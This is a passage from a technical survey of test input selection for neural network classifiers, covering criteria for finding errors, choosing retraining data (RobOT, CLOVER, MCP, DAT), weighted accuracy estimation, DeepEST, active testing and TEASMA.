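Liu and colleagues weren't trying to replicate this work, but they also tested both abilities and found that the two went together. Their method selects 30 checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, and measures how far each one's output probabilities for an input are from the finished network's. For example, if a checkpoint gives a review probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the finished network gives it 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.2. The method averages these distances, puts them on a common scale with the margin score and adds the two. Inputs rank high if the network's predictions for them kept changing during training or if its top two classes have similar probabilities.

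This ranking was the best over the full list on 13 of the 14 pairs. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on the top 20% of the inputs, with correct labels, and tested it on separate data. They report that accuracy was 1.5 to 5.9 points higher with their method's choices than with those of the other methods.

This result is hard to compare with Zhang and colleagues' because the experiment selected a fifth of the pool, whereas they compared sets of 50 to 200 inputs, some of them almost entirely mispredictions. One of the digit networks got only 1.1% of its test images wrong. If its pool had a similar error rate, even a perfect ranking would have produced a 20% sample with fewer than 6% mispredictions. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes where one network was only 55% accurate, a 20% sample could have consisted entirely of mispredictions.

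## Selection criteria built for retraining

Some selection criteria are designed to improve the network through retraining rather than to find more errors. They were mostly a response to neuron coverage, which testing tools had used to decide which inputs to keep. Four studies between 2019 and 2022 looked for a link between coverage and robustness (a network's resistance to altered inputs), and none found a useful one.

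### Coverage and robustness

Dong and colleagues compared 100 image classifiers using two estimates of robustness. The Lipschitz constant limits how far a network's outputs can move when its input changes by a given amount. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an input that would alter the network's answer. Neuron coverage had a weak negative rank correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29. But they ran the same test set through every network, so the result doesn't show what a team would gain by choosing inputs with higher coverage.

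Dong and colleagues also measured how much a set of adversarial examples raised coverage, and how much retraining on such examples raised robustness. The two were unrelated, except for one criterion that had a negative correlation on Cifar-10. They suggest that a few inputs are enough to reach high coverage, so it can't separate good test sets from poor ones. They also point out that a retrained network may be almost a new network, because training involves so much chance. On Cifar-10, robustness rose most in the networks that best kept the original network's correct answers.

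Yan and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on images from DeepHunter, a tool that alters images at random and keeps those that raise coverage. The networks did not steadily improve as the coverage of their training data rose. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the work on four image datasets, got the same result and added a more direct experiment. They rotated, blurred and brightened training images and kept only the ones that the network then got wrong. They retrained networks separately on the images that raised coverage and on those that did not, then compared the networks on 11 measures of quality.

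Both groups contained only mispredictions, so the comparison isolates the effect of coverage better than most. The networks retrained on coverage-raising errors were not significantly better on any measure (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). A small benefit is still possible, but a team would probably never notice it.

Yang and colleagues also found that repairs did not carry over from one kind of error to another. Attacks that follow the network's gradient exposed more errors than DeepHunter did, but retraining on those attacks made the networks slightly worse on the errors that DeepHunter had found. Those errors remained unrepaired even when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast and noise, although Yan and colleagues had blamed rotation and blurring, which gradient attacks can't perform. Clean accuracy fell in both kinds of retraining.

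The fourth study, *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022), involved finding people in crowds rather than classifying small images. It used YOLOv3, a network that draws a box around each person, and scored it by mean average precision, which combines how many people it finds with how many of its boxes are right. An altered image counted as a bug if the network's score on it was at most 60% of its score on the original (30% in a stricter version). In some runs, the image also had to raise coverage. The table gives the average improvement after retraining, as a percentage of the original score.

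| Bugs used in retraining | Test images | Coverage required | Coverage ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural alterations | Clean | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Natural alterations | Corrupted | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Natural alterations | Adversarial | 60.3 | 63.5 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9 | 36.4 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5 | 67.2 |

The network's original score on adversarial images was 28.71%, so a 60% relative improvement raises it to about 46%. Requiring higher coverage gave a smaller improvement in five of the six rows. These differences may be noise, since only two networks per kind of bug had no coverage requirement, but they are no reason to measure coverage.

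Pavlitskaya and colleagues set aside a third of their training images for finding bugs, then retrained the network on both the original and the altered version of each image that caused one. Retraining clearly helped, but the bugs may not account for all of the improvement. The network also trained on ordinary photographs it had never seen, which may be why its score on clean images rose by a quarter. They did not compare this with retraining on randomly chosen images from the same third.

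The severity of the bugs made little difference either. The results don't support Pavlitskaya and colleagues' conclusion that including milder bugs is better. On adversarial test images, the average improvement for networks retrained on natural alterations was 59.9% with the looser definition of a bug and 61.9% with the stricter one. For networks retrained on adversarial bugs, the averages were 64.2% and 64.3%.

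### RobOT and the first-order loss

If coverage doesn't identify useful training images, a criterion based on training itself might. Wang and colleagues built such a criterion into RobOT, their framework for generating tests for retraining. They started from adversarial training, which searches near each training image for the altered copy with the highest loss, then trains the network to classify that copy correctly. An altered image with a high loss is a strong adversarial example, so by this reasoning it should also be useful for retraining.

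The simplest score is the loss itself, which RobOT calls the zero-order loss. It works for comparing altered copies of the same image, but less well for comparing copies of different images. Some images are easy to push to a high loss, so selecting by raw loss would fill the retraining set with copies of them, and what the model learns from those copies may not generalise.

RobOT instead asks how close an altered image is to the highest loss available nearby. A generator that follows the gradient changes the pixels a little at a time in the direction that raises the loss. The loss usually climbs and then levels off, like a path approaching the top of a hill. The steepness of the ground shows how much climbing remains. For an altered image x′ this gives the first-order loss:

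FOL(x′) = ε × |∇L(x′)|

Here ε is the radius, the largest change allowed to an image, and |∇L(x′)| is the length of the loss gradient at x′. This gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, not the weights as in the earlier section on training steps. If the radius is 2 and two altered copies of an 80 sign have gradients of length 0.05 and 1.5, their first-order losses are 0.1 and 3. The first copy is near a local peak in the loss, so it is about as strong an adversarial example as its surroundings allow. Changing the second copy further could still raise its loss a lot. A small first-order loss therefore marks a strong example, although the name suggests the opposite.

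One weakness of the score is that the loss is also nearly flat around an ordinary photograph that the network classifies correctly with a probability of 0.9999, so a small value indicates a strong adversarial example only among images the network already misclassifies. RobOT's generator avoids this problem because it keeps only images that change the network's prediction.

The other weakness is in the derivation. The permitted region surrounds the original image x₀, not the altered one, so the largest first-order rise still available is

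ε × |∇L(x′)| − (x′ − x₀) · ∇L(x′)

RobOT's formula drops the second term. When an attack has already moved the image as far as the radius allows in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the two terms of the full formula cancel. The loss can't rise further, so this is the strongest example in the region. RobOT's score for it can still be large, which would mark it as weak.

In practice, the score tracks the strength of an attack. On a Cifar-10 network, images from projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack, had much lower first-order losses than images from a simpler one-step attack. More robust networks also tended to produce lower scores.

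RobOT uses the score to choose a retraining set in two ways:

- The bi-end strategy (BE-ST) takes half the set from the images with the smallest first-order losses and half from those with the largest. This mixes strong and weak adversarial examples.
- The k-multisection strategy (KM-ST) divides the range of first-order losses into k equal sections and picks the same number of images at random from each. With k = 10 and room for 200 images, it takes 20 from each section.

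Neither strategy simply takes the strongest examples, so RobOT's designers evidently thought that the mixture mattered too.

They compared both strategies with DeepGini, selecting 1% to 10% of a large collection of generated images and retraining on those images and the old data. Depending on the tool that generated the images, the two strategies improved robust accuracy by 30% to 85% more than DeepGini did. DeepGini tended to choose images with a lower loss. The table shows a harder test, in which networks retrained on images from two standard attacks were tested on images from three coverage-guided tools. Each figure is robust accuracy in percent, averaged over four datasets.

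| Test images made by | BE-ST | KM-ST | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 50.0 | 46.8 | 37.0 |
| DLFuzz | 41.4 | 39.8 | 31.9 |
| ADAPT | 45.3 | 42.5 | 33.4 |

Robust accuracy averaged 19 to 26 points lower in this experiment than on the standard attacks, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that retraining protects best against the kind of image it used. RobOT's strategies still outperformed DeepGini, but the experiment had no random baseline, which turned out to matter.

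### Fewer errors and a larger gain

RobOT's own generator is one of the clearest cases of a method that found fewer errors but improved the network more. Wang and colleagues ran it and ADAPT, a generator that looks for images that activate new neurons, for the same amount of time, then retrained a network on each generator's output. The table gives the results after 20 minutes.

| Data | Error-causing images, RobOT / ADAPT | Gain in robust accuracy (points), RobOT / ADAPT |
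|---|---|---|
| Digits | 7,226 / 8,943 | 68.0 / 54.4 |
| Clothing | 18,527 / 21,872 | 69.0 / 27.2 |
| House numbers | 24,864 / 33,692 | 40.0 / 34.5 |
| Colour photographs | 4,050 / 6,947 | 27.4 / 20.5 |

They also ran ADAPT and RobOT for 5 and 10 minutes. In all 12 comparisons, ADAPT made more error-causing images, but RobOT raised robust accuracy more. On average, ADAPT made 10,457 images and raised robust accuracy by 24.79 points, while RobOT made 7,897 and raised it by 39.67. The clothing images account for nearly two-thirds of RobOT's lead in accuracy gain. On house numbers and colour photographs, its average lead was about 4 points.

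In trying to cover more neurons, ADAPT often produced many variations on one original, so its extra errors may have been largely redundant. The test probably also favoured RobOT. Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with two attacks that follow the loss gradient. RobOT's generator uses gradients of the network's output probabilities and of the first-order loss, so its images probably resembled the test images more than ADAPT's did. In the SUNTest study described earlier, RobOT led ADAPT by only about a point and also exposed more errors.

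Gains in robust accuracy can cost clean accuracy. After retraining on 10% of the images from the standard attacks, the changes were small on three datasets:

| Data | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.02% | 98.95% |
| Clothing | 90.70% | 90.63% |
| Colour photographs | 90.39% | 90.13% |
| House numbers | 88.84% | 87.13% |

The house-number network lost 1.71 percentage points of accuracy, or about 445 more errors on its 26,032 test images. A team whose classifier mostly processes ordinary photographs might not accept that trade-off.

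### CLOVER and the missing baseline

Wang and colleagues, a different group from the earlier Wang and colleagues, later proposed the generator CLOVER in their work on context-aware fuzzing. They argue that the best altered images to retrain on are the most representative ones. If all the images close to an altered 80 sign fool the network in the same way, training on that sign should correct its neighbours too. But training on it fixes almost nothing else if only that exact image fools the network.

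Their score, contextual confidence, measures this directly. The program makes several copies of an altered image, adds a little random noise to each, and averages the probability that the network gives to the original wrong answer:

CC(t) = [p_v(t + noise_1) + … + p_v(t + noise_k)] / k

t is the altered image, v is the wrong label the network gives it and k is the number of noisy copies. In the paper's example, the network gives v probabilities of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70 on three copies, so the contextual confidence is 1.71/3 = 0.57. Another altered version of the same original has the same output probabilities as t but a contextual confidence of 0.82. DeepGini can't distinguish the two because it uses only the output probabilities, but CLOVER prioritises the second.

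CLOVER then builds the retraining set by taking the altered image with the highest contextual confidence from each original, then the second highest from each, and so on. With four originals and room for ten images, it takes two from each original and then the two best of the third-ranked images. This stops one easily altered original from filling the set.

Wang and colleagues compared this way of choosing with four others, using the same collection of adversarial examples and the same retraining procedure.

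| Compared with | Extra gain in robust accuracy from contextual confidence |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11–18% |
| KM-ST | 12–18% |
| BE-ST | 17–39% |
| DeepGini | 40–45% |

These are relative figures, so if random choice gained 20 points, contextual confidence would gain 22 to 24. The comparison includes a random baseline, which RobOT's experiment lacked. KM-ST did about as well as random choice, and BE-ST did no better. The group that extended RobOT into a later framework had also noticed that random choice sometimes came close to KM-ST. Random choice gained roughly 20% to 30% more than DeepGini. Much of RobOT's advantage over DeepGini may therefore have come from DeepGini's weakness on adversarial examples, not from the first-order loss.

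DeepGini is weak here because its score estimates how likely the network is to be wrong, and in a collection of successful attacks the network is wrong about every image. The score ranks first the images that the network only narrowly misclassified, and retraining on these improves the network little.

CLOVER also generates images by reusing changes that have already caused misclassifications. If a change makes the network classify one 80 sign as a 30, CLOVER applies it to other 80 signs that the network can be made to misclassify as a 30, adjusts the result along the gradient, and keeps whatever raises the contextual confidence. In full tests that included generation, CLOVER improved robust accuracy by 48–100% more than RobOT and 67–129% more than ADAPT.

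CLOVER also produced about 3.6 times as many error-causing images as RobOT and 2.5 times as many as ADAPT on ordinary networks, so its success could come from the number of errors, their quality, or both. Versions of CLOVER that used DeepGini's score or the first-order loss were generally less effective than the version with contextual confidence. The version with the first-order loss still beat RobOT, which suggests that the way CLOVER generates images matters as well as the score.

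### Criteria for an unlabelled pool

RobOT and CLOVER do not reduce labelling work, because each altered image inherits the existing label of its original. They are limited by training time and by accuracy on ordinary images, which usually falls as more adversarial examples are added.

Contextual confidence would also fail if the road-sign team applied it directly to its pool. The team could compute it for all 10,000 photographs because it needs no correct labels. But the network is usually right about a photograph when it classifies both the photograph and its noisy copies confidently, so the highest scores would go to clear signs that it already classifies correctly. The score identifies useful errors only after another method has separated errors from correct answers.

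Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple-Boundary Clustering and Prioritization to Promote Neural Network Retraining*, proposed a criterion for unlabelled data, MCP. It works in three steps:

1. Run the network on every input and note the two most probable classes.
2. Group the inputs by that pair of classes. Each group lies along one boundary, such as the one between "50 km/h" and "80 km/h".
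3. Divide the top probability by the second. Inputs with a ratio close to 1 are nearest the boundary. Take equal numbers of these from every group that isn't empty.

An ordinary uncertainty score might use most of the 200 labels on confusions between the 50 and 80 classes, if these are common. With MCP, if the pool has inputs along 50 boundaries, each boundary gets four labels, so retraining has some examples for redrawing every one. However, a confusion that occurs once in a thousand photographs gets as many labels as one that occurs every day. With 43 classes there are 903 possible pairs, so 200 labels might not cover them all. With two classes there is only one boundary, and MCP ranks inputs exactly as the margin score does.

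Shen and colleagues reported that their method produced significantly better networks than other methods did, across three networks and 33 simulated test settings. Hu and colleagues point out that these tests used only one mixture of data, 80% from the original source and 20% new, and retrained the networks on the chosen inputs alone. When they tried 11 mixtures, no existing criterion was best in all of them, and random selection did best when more than 70% of the pool came from shifted data.

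Their networks' accuracy suggests why. One digit classifier was 98.90% accurate on ordinary digits but 36.23% accurate on altered ones, so it would mispredict nearly two-thirds of a random sample from a pool of only altered digits. A method for finding errors offers little advantage there, and it can make the sample less representative.

Hu and colleagues designed DAT (distribution-aware test selection), which uses a separate detector to split the pool into inputs that resemble the training data and inputs that don't. From the familiar inputs, DAT selects those on which the network is most uncertain, because the network hasn't learned them well. From the unfamiliar ones, it takes a sample that represents the whole group, much as random selection would, while trying to keep the classes balanced. A team with a road-sign network trained on German signs would label the German signs on which the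 network is most uncertain, along with a representative sample of Norwegian ones.

DAT depends on a detector that learns from data known to be out-of-distribution. For the digit classifiers, Hu and colleagues used pictures of clothing. Real shifts are often subtler. By one measure, the detector's scores for ordinary Cifar-10 test images differed from its scores for the training images by 0.07, compared with 0.21 for brightened images and 0.60 for house numbers. The detector might easily classify a photograph taken in bright sun as familiar.

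They report improvements of up to 30.09% over other criteria under natural shifts, though this is a maximum and not a typical result.

*Robust Active Learning*, which linked a preference for high-entropy inputs to less robust networks, offers a third way to choose from a pool, a criterion called DRE. It chooses a set whose entropy scores are distributed like those of the whole pool. If 70% of the team's photographs have low entropy, about 70% of the chosen ones will too. DRE beat random choice by up to 3.84 points of robust accuracy. That gain is small, but the other criteria did worse than random choice by up to 22.50 points.

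CertPri, another criterion for pools, tries to calculate retraining value directly. For each unlabelled input, it calculates an upper limit on how much training on that input could reduce the loss, then ranks the inputs by that limit. The limit can be far above the real gain. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues say that more recent methods, including DeepGD, outperform both CertPri and MCP.

### What the two kinds of criteria reward

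The table uses four photographs of 80 km/h signs to show the difference between finding errors and choosing training data. It includes the probabilities for "80 km/h", "30 km/h" and "no overtaking" for each photograph. Only the loss column requires the correct label.

| Photograph | Probabilities (80, 30, no overtaking) | Misprediction? | DeepGini | MCP's ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, just misread | 0.48, 0.50, 0.02 | Yes | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.73 |
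| B, confidently misread | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | Yes | 0.04 | 98 | 4.61 |
| C, just read correctly | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | No | 0.62 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| D, clearly read correctly | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | No | 0.06 | 48.5 | 0.03 |

The network misclassifies A and B but not C, so an error count treats A and B as equal. Measured by loss, the network has by far the most to learn from B. RobOT's zero-order loss would rank B first, and CLOVER would also rank B above A if the network gave B's neighbours the same wrong answer. DeepGini and MCP both rank B last, below C, a sign the network classifies correctly.

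MCP is meant to select better training data, but the information available before labelling is the same for every purpose, so MCP misses confident errors just as the uncertainty scores do. This is why the criteria for pools closely resemble methods for finding errors when they score one input at a time. MCP's ratio is an uncertainty score, and DAT uses uncertainty for the familiar part of the pool. The criteria that can reward B, such as RobOT's and CLOVER's, work with images whose labels are already known.

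Criteria for finding faults and criteria for retraining differ more in how they treat a whole set of inputs. Thirty misread frames of one faded sign count as thirty mispredictions, but most of them would add little to retraining. The table shows how each criterion accounts for the rest of the set.

| Criterion | Preferred inputs | How the rest of the set matters | Needs correct labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
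| DeepGini | Probabilities spread over several classes | It doesn't | No |
| KM-ST | None in particular | Equal numbers from each range of first-order loss | Yes |
| CLOVER | Errors that nearby images share | Best image from each original comes first | Yes |
| MCP | Near-ties between two classes | Equal numbers from each boundary | No |
| DAT | Uncertain familiar inputs | Unfamiliar ones must represent their group | No |
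| DRE | None in particular | Entropy must be spread as in the pool | No |

Every criterion designed for retraining in the table has some rule about the selected set, and these rules often allow inputs that the network already classifies correctly. DRE deliberately includes confident predictions, most of them correct. DAT's sample of Norwegian signs will also contain some that the network classifies correctly. Labelling these inputs doesn't help a tester find errors, but retraining on them can help the network keep its correct answers on signs that resemble the ones it misclassifies.

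The aims of finding faults and improving the model overlap most when the tester counts distinct faults instead of mispredictions. Thirty mispredicted frames of one faded sign then count as one fault, so leaving out 29 of them makes room for inputs that reveal other faults and add variety to the training data. DATIS, from *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection* (2024), first selects inputs that are likely to cause errors, then uses the distances between them to remove those that may reveal the same fault. In tests on eight combinations of network and data, it beat 15 other methods both at revealing faults and at choosing inputs for retraining. DeepGD, which combines uncertainty with variety, also did best on both measures in its own tests.

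## What a set rich in mispredictions says about a model's accuracy

The road-sign team could also use its 200 labels to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new photographs. The estimate would be 40% from the set with 120 errors and 75% from a weaker ranking that found only 50, although the classifier's accuracy on the whole pool is 95% in both cases. The estimate depends on how the team chose the photographs as well as on the classifier, so the team can't rely on it without correcting for that selection.

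### How far off the raw scores are

Zhang and colleagues measured this error for the 15 criteria in their 2026 comparison, as the gap between the network's plain accuracy on each chosen set and its accuracy on the whole pool. The table gives the average gap over the 22 classification settings and includes DeepEST, a method designed to estimate accuracy.

| Criterion | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
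| Random choice | 1.97 |
| Standard deviation | 2.16 |
| Geometric diversity | 2.19 |
| DeepEST | 22.68 |
| DeepGini | 35.87 |
| Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) | 73.07 |

The two diversity criteria estimate accuracy almost as well as random choice, probably because they ignore the network's outputs and so select mispredicted inputs at about the rate found in the whole test set. The criteria that find the most errors give the least accurate estimates.

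A biased selection of test inputs can also make a network look better than it is. On the half-adversarial digits, the inputs selected by neuron coverage included so few errors that a network with 50% accuracy looked about 98% accurate.

With more labels, the accuracy estimated from random choice or geometric diversity gets close to the true accuracy, but the same isn't true of criteria designed to find errors. For one film-review network, raising the budget from 50–200 labels to 500–1,000 cut the gap between estimated and true accuracy from 4.1 points to 1.3 for random choice and from 4.3 to 0.4 for geometric diversity. DeepEST's gap fell only from 24.2 to 22.3, and DSA's was still 66.4, down from 80.8.

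DeepEST's result is surprising for a method built for this job. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it selects too many mispredicted inputs. DeepEST does this on purpose and includes a formula to correct for the extra errors, but the study seems to have left that formula out. On the weakest digit network, DeepEST's sets averaged 38 errors in 125, or 30.4%, while the true error rate was 5.1%. The difference of 25.3 points is close to the reported gap of 25.6, and the other two digit networks show similar agreement. The figure of 22.68 therefore describes the inputs DeepEST selected, without the correction that turns them into an estimate.

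### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

The correction is simple if the team picks inputs by chance and knows the chance for each one. An input with a 1 in 18 chance of selection stands for 18 inputs, so an error on it counts as 18 errors:

estimated error rate = (z_1/π_1 + z_2/π_2 + … + z_n/π_n) / N

Here N is the size of the pool, n is the number of labelled inputs, z is 1 for a misprediction and 0 for a correct answer, and π is the input's chance of selection. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952.

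Suppose a pool has 1,000 photographs, and the classifier is uncertain about 100 of them. A team labels 50 of the uncertain ones and 50 of the other 900, choosing at random within each group.

| Group | Photographs | Labelled | Wrong | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Others | 900 | 50 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 31 | | 78 |

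The raw error rate is 31% and the corrected rate is 7.8%. The corrected rate is still somewhat uncertain, because a single error among the high-confidence photographs contributes 1.8 of the 7.8 percentage points. If the team had found no errors there, the estimate would be 6.0%, and if it had found two, it would be 9.6%.

This is still better than random choice. If the group error rates in the table are right, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 100 photographs picked at random. The team also finds 31 errors, whereas random choice would find about eight.

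The best split for estimating accuracy differs from the best one for finding errors. Neyman allocation, a standard rule from survey sampling, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcomes within it. Here it would give 28 labels to the uncertain group and 72 to the rest. The standard error would fall to about 1.6 points, but the team would find only about 18 errors. The team doesn't know the error rates beforehand, so it has to guess the split from something like the network's confidence.

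### Why the top of a ranking can't be corrected

Most of the methods in the earlier sections sort the pool and take the top inputs instead of sampling, so inputs above the cut are selected with probability 1 and those below it with probability 0. No weight can correct for this, since 1/0 is undefined and no labelled input represents the ones below the cut.

Suppose the team labels only the 100 uncertain photographs and finds 60 errors. The raw error rate is 60%. The weighted formula gives 60/1,000, or 6.0%, because it counts the other 900 photographs as correct. The true error rate across all 1,000 could be anything from 6% to 96%.

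Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, showed that the shortfall equals the total loss on the ignored inputs divided by the size of the pool. If the model misclassifies 18 of the 900 ignored photographs in a pool of 1,000, the shortfall is 1.8 percentage points. The team can't calculate it without labelling some of the 900, which include the confident errors that an uncertainty score ranks last.

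They also give two ways to adapt a ranking method. The program can turn the scores into selection probabilities, so that high-scoring inputs are likely to be picked and the rest are unlikely but still possible. Or it can pick an input at random a fixed share of the time and take the top-ranked input otherwise.

When only a small share of the labelled inputs is chosen at random, the estimated error rate is right on average but too imprecise to be much use. If the road-sign team labels the top 180 photographs and 20 random ones from the remaining 9,820, each random one represents 491 photographs, so a single error among the 20 would add 4.9 percentage points to the estimate.

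### DeepEST

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) proposed DeepEST in *Operation is the hardest teacher* to find many errors and estimate accuracy with the same labels. They designed it because a good network makes very few errors on a representative sample of inputs. In one of their small-budget tests, 18 of 30 random samples contained no errors, so each of those 18 gave an estimated accuracy of 100% when the true accuracy was 99.05%.

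DeepEST works one label at a time:

1. Pick the first input at random.
2. For each later pick, use a risk score 80% of the time and choose at random otherwise. The risk score can be 1 minus the network's top probability, or a surprise adequacy. Riskier inputs have a higher chance of selection, but the score only comes into play once the set contains an input above a risk threshold.
3. After each label, estimate the number of errors in the pool as the errors found so far, plus 1/q if the new input is an error, where q was its chance at that step. Divide by the size of the pool.
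4. Average the estimates from all the steps.

The random picks give every input some chance of being selected, but that chance can be tiny. After 100 labels from a pool of 10,000, an input with a risk score near zero has a chance of about 0.2/9,900, or 1 in 49,500, of being picked next. If it is picked and the model mispredicts it, the error rate estimated from that step is 495%. Averaged over 200 labels, this one input adds about 2.5 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

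Guerriero and colleagues ran the method 30 times on each of five networks, with 200 labels per run. The table covers two versions, one that scores risk by confidence alone and one that combines confidence with DSA. The last two columns give the mean squared error of the accuracy estimate divided by the error from random choice, so figures below 1 mean the method did better.

| Network and data | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence | Errors found: combined | Squared error: confidence | Squared error: combined |
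|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| LeNet5, digits | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 1.58 | 0.06 |
| ConvNet12, Cifar-10 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 1.58 | 0.36 |
| VGG16, Cifar-10 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 7.24 | 1.97 |
| VGG16, Cifar-100 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 3.34 | 1.45 |

On every network, the confidence version found the most errors but gave a less precise estimate than random choice. The combined version found fewer errors but gave a more precise estimate than random choice on three of the five networks. With only 30 runs, a few unlucky picks could change these ratios a lot, but the pattern is consistent with how rare, heavily weighted errors affect an estimate.

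*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a later paper by the same group, compared DeepEST with seven other sampling methods on 11 networks. In 24 comparisons, DeepEST was never among the three most precise methods, while simple random choice was among them 12 times. The most consistent method was in the top three 22 times. It works like the example with two groups, but sorts the pool into ten groups by confidence or surprise, divides the labels by Neyman allocation and picks at random within each group. On digits, with groups based on confidence, it found 38 errors in 200 labels, compared with 15 for random choice and 81 for DeepEST. Its gain in precision over random choice was often not statistically significant, so finding more errors is the better reason to use it.

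### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, looked for the selection probabilities that give the most precise estimate. Ideally, the probability of picking an input is proportional to the network's loss on it. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, each of the 78 errors in the example would have a probability of 1/78. Every correct answer would have a probability of 0, which does no harm because its loss is zero. One label would then be enough, since the estimate would be 78/1,000, or 7.8%, whichever error the team drew.

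This requires already knowing the errors, so Kossen and colleagues approximate it with a surrogate, another model that predicts the correct label. Suppose the road-sign classifier gives "30" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a sticker-covered 80 sign. Based on that probability, the chance of an error is 0.01, so the program would almost never pick the photograph. If a surrogate gives "30" a probability of only 0.40, the expected error is 0.60 and the program is much more likely to pick it.

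For a network trained on only 250 clothing images, selecting test inputs by the network's own probabilities did worse than random choice. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate there because it made different mistakes from the network. For networks trained on full datasets, active testing with a group of separately trained networks as the surrogate needed about a quarter as many labels as random choice on clothing and Cifar-10, and about half as many on Cifar-100. Most of these tests estimated the average loss, but the saving was similar for accuracy on Cifar-10.

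The weights are slightly different from those in the two-group example, because each label removes an input from the pool and changes everyone else's chances. Kossen and colleagues use a formula from Farquhar and colleagues. The m-th of M labels has the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

where q_m is the chance that the program gave the input at that step. Under random choice q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. An input with twice that chance has a weight of about a half when the budget is small compared with the pool.

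The team shouldn't reuse these weights for retraining. Farquhar and colleagues found that they helped when fitting simple models such as linear regression, but could be useless or harmful when training neural networks. Retraining and estimating accuracy also call for different inputs. The handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is nearly worthless for retraining, but it counts towards the error rate like any other input, so an estimate has to account for it. A popular score for choosing training data, which avoids such ambiguous inputs, did worse at estimation than plain entropy.

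Active testing is harder to apply to language models, because retraining a surrogate after every label would take too much computation. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead kept the surrogate fixed and put a few labelled examples in its prompt. On text classification, a surrogate with 7 billion parameters could be used to test a model ten times its size, and estimation error was typically 25% to 50% lower than when choosing test inputs at random. The method failed most clearly on a dataset with many wrong labels.

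They also compared their approach with *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), which uses the surrogate's predictions to estimate the loss on every input in the pool. This works well with a good surrogate, but a crude one distorts the estimate directly, whereas with weighting it only makes the estimate noisier.

Even so, the noise can cancel the benefit. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* applied the same weights to models that write out their answers and did no better than random choice. The surrogate was often confident about questions that the tested model got wrong, and the huge weights on those questions outweighed the rest. The paper's own method instead sorts questions into five groups by semantic entropy, samples some groups more heavily and picks at random within each, so no single question can have an extreme weight. With 70 labels, its squared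 error was up to 28% lower than with random choice.

### Comparing two models

Suppose the team is choosing between classifiers A and B, and it already has the 100 labels it collected using A's uncertainty. It runs B on the same photographs. B gets 12 of the 50 that A was uncertain about wrong, and 3 of the 50 others.

| Classifier | Raw error rate | Corrected error rate | Standard error of the corrected rate |
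|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 7.8% | 1.8 points |
| B | 15% | 7.8% | 3.0 points |

The raw figures make B look twice as good as A because the team chose photographs to expose A's errors, not B's. After weighting, the two are level. The weights also work for B, since they depend only on how the team picked the photographs. But B's estimate is less precise than a random sample would have given, because more of B's errors lie among the photographs that the team sampled thinly.

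Two classifiers still can't be compared fairly when each picks its own uncertain photographs. Kossen and colleagues warn that the raw score on such a set is further off for overconfident models, which makes it unreliable for choosing between models. It is safer to test both on the same random sample, or to have a third model choose the inputs, as Berrada and colleagues do by using only a surrogate's predictions. The third model shouldn't resemble one candidate much more than the other.

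If the team only wants to know which classifier is more accurate, it can skip every photograph on which the two agree, because they are either both right or both wrong there. Running both classifiers on the pool takes little compute. If they disagree on 200 of the 10,000 photographs, labelling those 200 gives the exact difference in accuracy on the pool, but not the accuracy of either classifier.

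A's old errors are a very poor test of whether a replacement is better, because A scores 0% on them by definition and almost any other classifier will beat it. Suppose A gets 500 of the 10,000 photographs wrong, and B gets 800 wrong, including 300 of A's 500. B then scores 40% on A's old errors, although it makes 60% more mistakes than A overall.

The same is true of a retrained version of A, even if the team kept those errors out of the retraining data. It might correct 400 of the 500 errors but misclassify 450 other photographs that A classified correctly. It would then get 80% of the old failures right and still be slightly less accurate than A. The old errors are useful for checking that particular problems have gone away, but the team needs a fresh sample, random or properly weighted, to find out whether the classifier has improved.

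### A good test set and a good model

If a classifier gets every photograph in a test set right, the classifier may be very good or the set may be too easy to expose its faults, and weighting doesn't help determine which. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) designed *TEASMA* to tell these apart before anyone labels the set. It predicts the set's fault detection rate, which is the share of distinct faults the set could reveal. To do this, it uses mutants, which are copies of the network with small deliberate changes to their weights, neurons or layers.

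1. Make many mutants of the trained network.
2. Draw subsets of the training data, whose labels the team already has. For each subset, calculate a mutation score, which in its simplest form is the share of mutants that get at least one input wrong that the original network gets right. Calculate the subset's actual fault detection rate as well.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the fault detection rate from the mutation score.
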